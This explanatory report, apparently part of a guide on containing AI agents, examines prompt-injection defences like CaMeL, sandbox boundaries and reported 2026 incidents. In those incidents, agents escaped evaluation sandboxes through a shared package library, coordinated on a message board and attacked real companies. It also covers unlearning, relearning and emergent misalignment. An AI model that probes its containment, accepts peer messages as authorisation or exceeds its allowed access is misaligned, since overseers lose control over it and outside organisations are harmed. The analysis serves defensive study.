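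It is also unclear whether strong models need CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without it, while GPT-4.1 fell for 36% of them. But this only shows how the model tends to respond to a fixed set of attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating it as general robustness, because attackers who adapted their methods in a large competition succeeded against every frontier model tested. CaMeL's protection against added steps doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

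Several projects have tried to extend the design:

- **Several agents.** Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a group of agents can be insecure even if each one uses CaMeL, because one agent may pass on a stranger's text as part of its own instruction to another. Their fix sends instructions and data through separate channels. No attack in their test succeeded against it.
- **Whole plans.** Nikolaou and colleagues check a plan before any tool runs. They can reject a plan that disconnects a computer from the network without prior approval, and tell the model what to repair.
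- **Stronger guarantees.** Garby and colleagues found gaps in how CaMeL tracks its labels and built a successor with machine-checked proofs. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL without policies and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.
- **Screens and clicks.** Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen, it solved 62 of 109 tasks within five attempts, but only 31 on the first.

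The remaining failures involve false or misleading data, which a design that fixes an agent's possible steps cannot detect. In both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent, the user had asked it to pay whatever a file specified, and the attacker had changed the file. Foerster and colleagues found that misleading content on a screen can steer an agent towards a harmful choice within its approved plan.

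The sorter already has much of CaMeL's protection, because its steps never change and the model chooses only a folder. It also has the same weakness, since hidden text in a résumé can still change which folder the model chooses. CaMeL would therefore add little protection. It would add much more to an agent that reads applications, searches the web and writes to candidates.

### What remains when an agent can only read or advise

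If the employer removes the filing tool, the sorter only recommends a folder and the recruiter moves every application. The fairness problem remains almost intact, though, because biased recommendations changed what reviewers decided in the experiment that Roy and colleagues cite. The employer can stop testing the filing tool but still needs its fairness test.

Read-only agents can also leak data to the people they serve. If a staff assistant's credential covers every personnel file, an employee who has no right to see a colleague's salary could ask the assistant for it. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. To prevent this, the policy check has to apply the user's permissions to reads as well as changes.

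An agent's bad advice can cause damage the agent couldn't cause itself if people with more access act on it. According to the tutorial site HackerNoobTips (2026), an internal agent at Meta posted mistaken advice on a company forum in March 2026 without human approval. The events that followed exposed sensitive company and user data to unauthorised employees for about two hours. Requiring approval for the post might have helped, but only if the approver knew enough to spot the mistake. Limits on what employees could expose would have helped whether the advice came from an agent or a person.

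Some advice leaves no visible action to check. Safin and Balta's other worked example is a tool that tells people which public funding programmes they might qualify for. An agent turns each programme's criteria into a rule, and nobody approves the individual rules. When eligibility is unclear, the tool leaves the decision to the applicant. But if a wrong rule makes the tool confidently exclude someone, that person may never apply, and the funding office has no application to review. The same rule excludes everyone in the same position, so having a person read each new rule once would prevent more harm than monitoring the answers one by one.

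## Sandboxes and network isolation

The sorter has two tools, so its employer can write a rule for each one. A coding agent is harder to limit this way because its most useful tool runs whatever program the model writes, and nobody can list everything a program might do. Developers instead run the program in a sandbox, which limits what it can reach. With the sandbox in place, some developers relax other checks, such as human approval of each command.

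### What each kind of boundary separates

Shayon (2026), in *Let's discuss sandbox isolation*, points out that the many designs people call "isolated" have different boundaries and fail in different ways. Many of the differences concern the kernel, the core of an operating system. A program has to go through the kernel to open a file or use the network, so a flaw in the kernel can give the program access that the rules forbid.

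| Boundary | What it separates | What it still shares |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | One program from the files and connections it doesn't need | The computer's kernel, and any files the rules allow |
| Container | A group of programs, which get their own view of files, processes and network | The host computer's kernel |
| Virtual machine | A whole operating system with its own kernel | The physical computer, and the hypervisor, the software that divides it up |
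| Physically separate network | Whole computers, with no link to other networks | The people who use it, and whatever data and software they carry in or out |

Suppose 20 agents run on one computer. If each runs in a container, they all share one kernel, so an agent that exploits a flaw in it may reach the other 19. If each runs in a virtual machine, an agent that takes over its own kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. Willison, summarising a guide by Luis Cardoso, also lists an intermediate design called gVisor, which gives a container a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program.

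iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* states bluntly that "containers don't contain", because kernels have flaws. Virtual machines are stronger, but they have flaws too. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a test by the security company Trail of Bits, which concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot hold an agent that is good at hacking.

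Physical separation removes the network link altogether. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) at Harvard describes a proposal called Guillotine, which would keep powerful models on hardware with no outside connection and with built-in fail-safes, like the containment structures of a nuclear power plant. However, a coding agent on this hardware cannot download software or read documentation online, so somebody has to bring these in, and every delivery is a possible route across the boundary.

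The sorter runs no programs of its own, so the strength of its kernel matters less than the network rules around it.

### Anthropic's design for its own products

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes how the company limits three products built on its Claude models. One of them, Claude Code, works on a programmer's own computer. It originally asked for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and they paid less attention as the requests piled up. (The 93% alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have been harmless.)

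Anthropic then added a process sandbox. Inside it, Claude Code can read files and change those in the project folder, but it has no network access by default. It mostly runs without asking for permission, and the sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. Anthropic writes that "a tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight."

The 84% figure measures interruptions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often Claude Code caused damage before and after the change. Better evidence for the sandbox comes from an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included routine steps and an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Its training gave almost no protection because the instruction came from the legitimate user. A sandbox that kept the credentials out of reach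 and blocked the connection would have stopped the theft whatever the model did.

The right design also depends on who uses the product. A programmer can usually judge whether a command is dangerous, but the office workers who use Claude Cowork usually can't. Cowork therefore runs code in a virtual machine that contains only the folder the user has chosen. The user's credentials stay outside, and the folder can be set to read-only or to allow changes but not deletions. The third product, claude.ai, runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers and discards the files after each session. This puts very little at risk, but it prevents Claude from working on the user's own files.

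Anthropic gave up some isolation to make Cowork more reliable. At first the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, so any fault in the virtual machine made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the part that plans and talks to the user outside, but still runs code inside. It also moved local MCP servers, the programs that provide extra tools, onto the user's computer, and treats them like any other software the user installs. A customer who hears that Cowork "runs in a virtual machine" should therefore ask which tools run outside it.

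Isolation can also weaken oversight unintentionally. Many companies install security software that monitors programs on employees' computers, but this software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic accepts that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Permitted routes belong to the boundary

A useful agent usually needs some network access. Cowork, for example, has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its network rules allowed that address. An outside researcher found that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. The network check allowed the upload because the address was approved.

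The virtual machine was not breached, but data still got out through an address on Anthropic's allowlist. Anthropic concluded that approving an address also approves everything the agent can do there, including uploading files to a stranger's account. It had previously treated the allowlist as a list of safe destinations. Anthropic fixed the problem by accepting only requests that carry the session's own credential.

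The sorter could have a similar gap. If an outside supplier hosts its model, the employer has to allow connections to that supplier. A rule that checks only the supplier's address is weaker than one that also requires connections to use the employer's own account.

Isolation also depends on the security of any services that agents share. Suppose a company blocks its agents from the internet but lets them install software from an internal library, which downloads new packages when an agent requests them. The library is connected to the internet, so an agent can get online if a flaw lets it use the library to contact other addresses. If agents can also write to the library, they can leave messages for one another.

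Anthropic found that the hypervisor, gVisor and similar widely used components were dependable across its products, while its own custom network filter failed. The widely used components have been attacked and repaired for years, so a reviewer with limited time should probably start with the newer software that connects a sandbox to everything outside it.

### When the sandbox replaced other safeguards

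In 2026, using isolation to justify lighter oversight failed in tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies measure how well a model can break into computers before they release it. They ran these tests without the classifiers that block dangerous requests in their products, because a blocked model would score badly even if it were capable, and they relied on the sandbox to keep the tests safe.

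This reasoning justifies removing safeguards that change a model's score, but not a monitor that only watches and alerts a person, because such a monitor doesn't affect the score. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anthropic also ran its tests without its usual monitoring for misuse.

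### OpenAI: a flaw in a shared service

OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the agents could install software through a shared internal library. OpenAI assumed the library would only supply packages. In July, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in it and reached the internet. Dubach sums up the design failure in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*: "An allowed dependency became an Internet path."

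The agents were looking for the answers to their test and guessed that these might be stored at Hugging Face. Between July 11 and 13, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, and copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

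Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents' access on July 13 and disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* describes how the two companies realised on July 20 that they were looking at the same incident.

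OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to stop the agents:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the library as a message board, and also saw forbidden internet access.
- On June 27, a security alert led staff to one of the hacking tests. They decided that it didn't need to stop.
- On July 5, after the library had crashed, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt it and removed the shared credential.
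- The tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

So some oversight was still working, but the people who saw the warnings either didn't understand them or didn't pass them on. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports a related criticism from Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois. Alabi argues that OpenAI should have reassessed the risk each time the agents gained new abilities, instead of relying on an assessment made at the start of the test.

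The main account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a separate 91-page analysis. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from July 7 to 13.

OpenAI concluded that its isolation needed strengthening and that the models had behaved in a misaligned way. It called the incident an "outlier scenario", pointing to impossible tasks, great persistence, and messages that drew agents away from their assignments. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The scale of the July attack may well have been unusual, but agents had been probing the same library since at least early May, during ordinary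 training. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot", which fits this record better than "outlier scenario".

### Anthropic: an open connection

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. These involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500.

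An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests. Anthropic believed that they had no internet access, and its prompts told the models so. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the connection was open. Models that couldn't reach their practice targets went on to attack real ones:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
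- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The model then used stolen credentials to get further into the systems of one of the victims, a security company.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 outside targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

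Anthropic identified all three incidents by July 24, and told Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents, although the earliest dated from April. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

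The fourth incident had therefore gone unnoticed for about seven months. Each run involved lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so an alert for unexpected outside connections would have given someone time to step in.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a test. Anthropic reasoned that the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise because it had told them there was no internet. It was also encouraged that its newest model had stopped on its own.

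### Why Anthropic changed its view

Anthropic revised this judgement after a longer investigation and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now saw two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which a model pursues a task despite possible harm.

The most informative experiments restarted a model partway through an incident and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 mention possible harm more often, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence one piece at a time were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. So the false statement in the prompt doesn't fully explain the attack.

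Of the other two models, Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The research model, whose decision to stop had looked encouraging in July, continued its attack in most of the reruns.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This is an improvement, but 30% is still far too high to rely on the model's disposition if a sandbox fails.

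Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. This is compatible with its later view, because the open connection let the models reach real companies, but their behaviour explains why they attacked them. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute support this distinction. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions, which therefore can't be attributed to a broken sandbox.

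| Case | State of the boundary | Would sound isolation have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four incidents | Open, though Anthropic believed it was closed | Yes, according to Anthropic |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Closed, but with flaws in a shared service | Probably, if it had covered the shared service |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open on purpose | Only by removing access that the testers wanted |
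| The gym-booking agent | Open to the booking system, which the agent needed | No, because its permission was too broad |

The Coalition for Secure AI makes the same distinction, classifying the Mythos 5 incident as a failure of containment and the gym booking as a failure of authority.

### Would the missing safeguards have helped?

Both companies later tested their usual safeguards against records of the incidents. Anthropic found that the classifiers for one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that its production instructions and software can make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer in the same kind of test.

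These results probably overstate the safeguards' effectiveness somewhat. Each company tested its own product, and OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had let the tests continue after the alert in June. But the results suggest that both companies had removed checks that were likely to catch the sandbox failure.

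Anthropic found that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true, so the model's error caused the monitor to fail too. A record of network connections would have been a better second safeguard, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes.

### How much does stronger isolation help?

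Some security experts blame OpenAI's sandbox more than the strength of its models. Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, thinks a freely available model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could have escaped the same way. If Ptacek is right, better engineering could restore much of the case for lighter oversight. But the conclusion from Trail of Bits suggests that a sandbox that was adequate last year may not hold a more capable model.

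OpenAI's account supports both views. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which takes considerable skill. But Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, criticises OpenAI for leaving a publicly known kernel flaw unrepaired for weeks. Agents later used that flaw to extend their access inside OpenAI's network.

Separate layers slowed the agents down. One agent took full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and then tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's independent network controls blocked the connection. The agent got out only because the shared library offered another route. If the library had been unable to contact outside addresses, the agent might not have reached the internet even with control of the virtual machine.

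In another example, the agents took over a container that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone on the internet. Modal's technical chief, whom Willison also quotes, says the company's own isolation held. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the claim comes from Modal itself, and OpenAI's report doesn't establish how hard the agents tried to get further.

OpenAI has since added separate layers of network control and moved risky code into virtual machines. Even so, Green reports that OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model in late September because an agent had again found a way to reach an outside service. Stronger isolation probably makes escapes rarer, but not yet rare enough to stop monitoring agents skilled at hacking.

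### Agents in separate sandboxes

Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, raises a problem that isolating each agent more strictly doesn't solve. OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes, but they could leave each other instructions in the shared library, and these instructions changed what other agents did. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green calls this "the two halves of a worm". A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Here, one half is a message that takes over the agent that reads it, and the other is an agent that passes the message on.

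One escape is much more serious if agents can share how they did it. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out (the numbers are invented). If they can't communicate, the expected number of escaped agents is 0.1. If the first one to escape can tell all the others how, there is about a 9.5% chance that all 1,000 get out, and the expected number rises to about 95. The chance that at least one agent escapes is the same in both cases, so testing one sandbox at a time would miss most of the increase in expected escapes.

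Messages can also weaken an agent's restraint. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face because this seemed to go beyond its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as permission. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part.

Green argues that personal AI agents could spread a worm in the same way, through email, Slack or shared documents. Green cites OpenAI research showing that models will pass on instructions that copy themselves, but adds that nobody has yet seen such an attack outside a test. OpenAI's agents also had unusually strong reasons to cooperate, because many were stuck on the same test. Assistants that work for different people may have less in common, although a message that takes over an assistant doesn't need the assistant to share the sender's goals.

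In a test environment, stronger isolation can remove most of this risk. The operator can give each agent its own copy of the software library, or a shared copy that no agent can write to. Isolating an agent that answers email is much harder, because its job is to exchange messages with strangers. The operator can still restrict what the agent does after reading a message, but can't block all messages.

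The sorter can pass very little information of its own to another agent. Suppose a second agent reads the folders and invites the chosen applicants to interviews. By choosing one of five folders, the sorter can pass on at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, per application. Over 3,000 applications a year, that comes to about 870 bytes, or roughly 150 words, if the order and timing of the filings carry no information. The two agents could coordinate far more easily through a free-text notes field. But the sorter also passes on each résumé unchanged, including any hidden instructions from the applicant, so the employer should treat the contents of the "interview" folder as untrusted, even though its own system put them there.

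## Narrow training and removed capabilities

Tool limits and sandboxes restrict how a model can use its abilities, while narrow training is meant to limit the abilities themselves. If the sorter's model had never learned to write software, a network connection left open by mistake would matter much less. But "narrow" can describe four different kinds of model, and only some of them lack the abilities a buyer would expect them to lack.

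### Four kinds of narrow model

Suppose four suppliers each offer the employer a narrow model for the sorter.

| Kind | What the supplier does | What the model lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built | Trains a new model only on past applications and the folders recruiters chose | Almost everything except sorting |
| Fine-tuned | Trains a general-purpose model further on sorted applications | Probably nothing |
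| Filtered | Leaves out all text on a chosen subject, such as dangerous biology, and trains a general-purpose model on the rest | Much of that subject |
| Unlearned | Trains a general-purpose model on everything, then tries to remove a subject | Often much less than it seems to |

The purpose-built model has the firmest limit because its training data contained no code and it can output only the name of a folder.

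Fine-tuned models are the easiest to misjudge. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study's finding that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds only a thin "wrapper" on top. So a model that only sorts applications in a demonstration may still be able to write software.

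Filtered and unlearned models are harder to tell apart, because both do badly when someone tests them on the missing subject.

### Leaving a subject out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a language model that never reads about a dangerous subject stays ignorant of it. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used related facts that are not themselves dangerous as a substitute for knowledge of biological weapons.

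O'Brien and colleagues' filter had two stages. A simple program searched every document for words on a list, such as "pathogen", and kept the roughly 92% that contained few or none of them. A small AI classifier then read the remaining documents and removed those that were really about the subject. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged. Even then, they saw no drop in the model's unrelated abilities.

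The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the harder of two tests of the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to add the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training. When they fine-tuned the models on unrelated Wikipedia text, the filtered models still lacked the knowledge, while the added safeguards quickly stopped working. The Wikipedia result matters more to an ordinary customer, who might adapt a model for office work without knowing that this could remove a safeguard.

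The computing needed to overcome this resistance costs little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such retraining run costs less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues expect the training text to be harder to get than the computing. The test questions and data they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material should be even harder to assemble. Filtering therefore protects best where the missing knowledge is hard to find elsewhere.

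Filtering training data also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data without toxic text were not consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, which a filter can remove, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without any precise knowledge. If this is right, filtering can limit a model's capability but is a poor way to improve its behaviour.

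### Stronger filters, and a challenge to the evidence

Several projects in 2026 tried to improve on this method, mostly using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent unfiltered model used about 30 times less. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, although leading commercial models are far larger than any they tested.

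Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and used some of the removed medical documents to push the model away from the subject throughout its training. They then counted how much medical text it took to bring each model level with an unfiltered one at predicting medical articles. For models with about a billion parameters, the results were:

| Method | Medical text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
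| Filtering documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens |

A short book has about 100,000 tokens, so the difference is between one book and about 20. This is a large relative improvement, but 20 books is still only about 0.01% of the text the model originally learned from. (These figures aren't comparable with O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million tokens. Predicting medical articles is a different goal from answering expert questions, and a model may get part of the way just by picking up the style.)

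A supplier may also want to offer the same model with and without knowledge of a subject. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained with separate modules for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity. Switching off a module has roughly the same effect as filtering that subject out of the training data, so one supplier could serve a virology laboratory and the sorter's employer from a single model. For five combinations of abilities, the modular approach cost a fifth as much as training five filtered models.

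*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) challenges the explanation for O'Brien and colleagues' result. A model can have many mathematically equivalent versions, which give identical answers but learn at different speeds. In one such version, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model learned a set of biology questions about as well as the unfiltered one, reaching 69.3% against 68.9%. Rosati and colleagues also found a version of the unfiltered model that learned more slowly than the filtered one, so slow relearning doesn't prove that information is missing.

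They also suggest that filtering may give little or no resistance once this is taken into account, but their data are less clear. On questions outside the retraining set, the filtered model still scored lower, at 54% against 60%, though the difference is uncertain because they ran each test only three times. The safer conclusion is that a supplier shouldn't promise a minimum retraining cost based on a single method of attack.

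Retraining requires control over the weights. If the supplier keeps the weights on its own servers and doesn't let customers fine-tune the model, the employer and its applicants can't retrain it. Filtering is therefore a much firmer limit in a hosted model than in one that anybody can download.

### Does unlearned knowledge return?

Knowledge removed from a model usually comes back when somebody makes a serious effort to recover it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites an evaluation in which researchers retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts and then tested the models on the others. More than 88% of the knowledge came back. Since the retraining didn't include the tested facts, the models must have kept most of them.

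The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a similar result on a biology test. The model scored 64.4% before unlearning, and researchers later brought its score back to 64.7%. The study behind these figures concluded that existing methods mostly hide knowledge, much as a trained refusal does. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task also sometimes undoes the unlearning by accident.

A low score right after unlearning is therefore weak support for an inability argument. Several of these papers propose newer methods that may hold up better, but a buyer should assume that the model may still have capabilities in an unlearned subject.

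### What a search tool gives back

Even a model that really lacks some knowledge can use it when somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. The questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract, so this shows only that the models could read. But that ability is enough for a model to use knowledge it lacks if a search tool finds the right page.

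*Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on unlearned models. The scores below show how closely the models' answers matched the facts that the researchers had tried to remove.

| Removed knowledge | Original model | After unlearning | After unlearning, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from copyrighted books | 37.9 | 9.7 | 29.8 |
| Facts about public figures | 57.7 | 44.6 | 68.6 |

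With tools, the unlearned model scored higher on public figures than the original model had without tools. Chen and colleagues then trained the unlearned model not to look up the removed facts, which lowered its score from 68.6 to 47.5. This helps, but it relies on a trained habit instead of a missing capability, and the habit can fail like any other disposition. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) points out that an agent could also recover removed information from its memory, since its saved notes and documents may still contain the information or enough fragments to reconstruct it.

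O'Brien and colleagues reasonably reply that if a model can find something with a search tool, a person could probably find it the same way, so the model adds little danger. This is convincing for single facts that are easy to look up, but less convincing for an agent that can read hundreds of technical papers and combine what it finds, which few people have the time or training to do.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's handling of a chosen subject. Circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using the supplied abstracts, but no combination of safeguards held up when a model was both retrained and supplied with text.

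A limit on what an AI system knows therefore depends on limits on what it can access. The sorter has no search tool and reads only applications, so it would mostly still lack knowledge of a subject that its supplier had filtered out. If the employer later added web search, the supplier's evidence about the model would still be correct but would no longer describe what the sorter could do.

### When narrow fine-tuning changes behaviour broadly

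Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a model's disposition in ways unrelated to the task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves and argued for the eradication of humanity.

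The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, but 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. A comparison model fine-tuned on secure code didn't show the effect, so the cause was the flaws in the examples, not just the narrowness of the task.

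Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models, training separate versions of each on secure and insecure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in each of two training runs. Three others did so in one run. In one test, the models had to finish a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. The version trained on secure code said it would "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

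Bad advice has a stronger effect than bad code. All 12 models became misaligned when Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice, although their test included questions about safety and harm that were close to the training material. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got similar results at OpenAI with wrong advice in eight fields, including law, health and car maintenance. After training on wrong car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Correct advice in the same fields had no such effect.

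Later work confirms that the effect exists but makes it look less uniform:

- Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found that it depends on superficial features of the training data. Some models seemed to recover quickly with good examples, but most of this recovery disappeared once the researchers allowed for the length of the answers.
- Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned models on human-written web pages about villains and domination. This didn't reliably cause the effect, but artificial questions and answers based on the same pages did.
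- Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models on 13 sets of training data. Models with the same overall rate could differ greatly in what they did wrong, such as deceiving users or abusing them. Comparison models, trained on the same prompts with good answers, showed almost no effect.

Developers can often prevent this misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models trained on insecure code learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of seven cases, stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the new skill. Stopping early never worked this well for models trained on reckless medical advice. Wang and colleagues used 200 good examples to reverse the misalignment from insecure code, but Rao and colleagues' result is a reason to check such repairs carefully.

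Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning two models on only school maths problems made them substantially less safe. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), which covers 138 fine-tuned models, suggests why. The models could still internally distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but they refused less often.

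If the employer fine-tunes the sorter's model on its recruiters' past decisions, it can't rely on the supplier's safety tests of the original model. Some of those decisions may have been unfair, and it is unclear whether training on unfair decisions could change a model as broadly as training on bad advice does. Even if it did, the sorter's access limits would confine the damage to misfiled applications.

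### Are specialised biology models low-risk?

Some of the narrowest models in use work with proteins or DNA. A protein language model learns from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, much as a chatbot's model learns from sentences. It can predict how a mutation will affect a protein, but it can't send email or break into a computer. All its ability is in one field, though, and that field includes dangerous viruses. Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, warn that people could misuse such models to help design new pathogens.

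Developers usually release these models for anyone to download, and their main safeguard has been to leave some data out of training. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded many viral proteins.

Maiwald and colleagues tested this safeguard by training protein models from scratch with and without viral proteins. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins and about the same on others. From the smallest model size to the largest, 3 billion parameters, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% as much for other proteins.

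The safeguard was cheap to reverse, however. Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance, for less than $80 in computing for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. But O'Brien and colleagues counted on the data being difficult to get, and most of the relevant protein data is public.

Some of the ability came back without any viral data. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory results for other proteins closed 63% of its original gap in predicting viral mutations, and 33% on a second set of tests with less similar proteins. A laboratory that adapts a filtered model for legitimate work could therefore unintentionally restore part of what the developer left out.

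These results measure skill with viral proteins, and Maiwald and colleagues stress that they don't measure the ability to cause harm. No benchmark yet estimates that ability from protein skill for this kind of model. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and studied a single family of models, which is relatively weak on viruses to begin with. The evidence therefore shows that leaving out data is a weak safeguard for a published model, but it doesn't show how dangerous the model is with or without that data.

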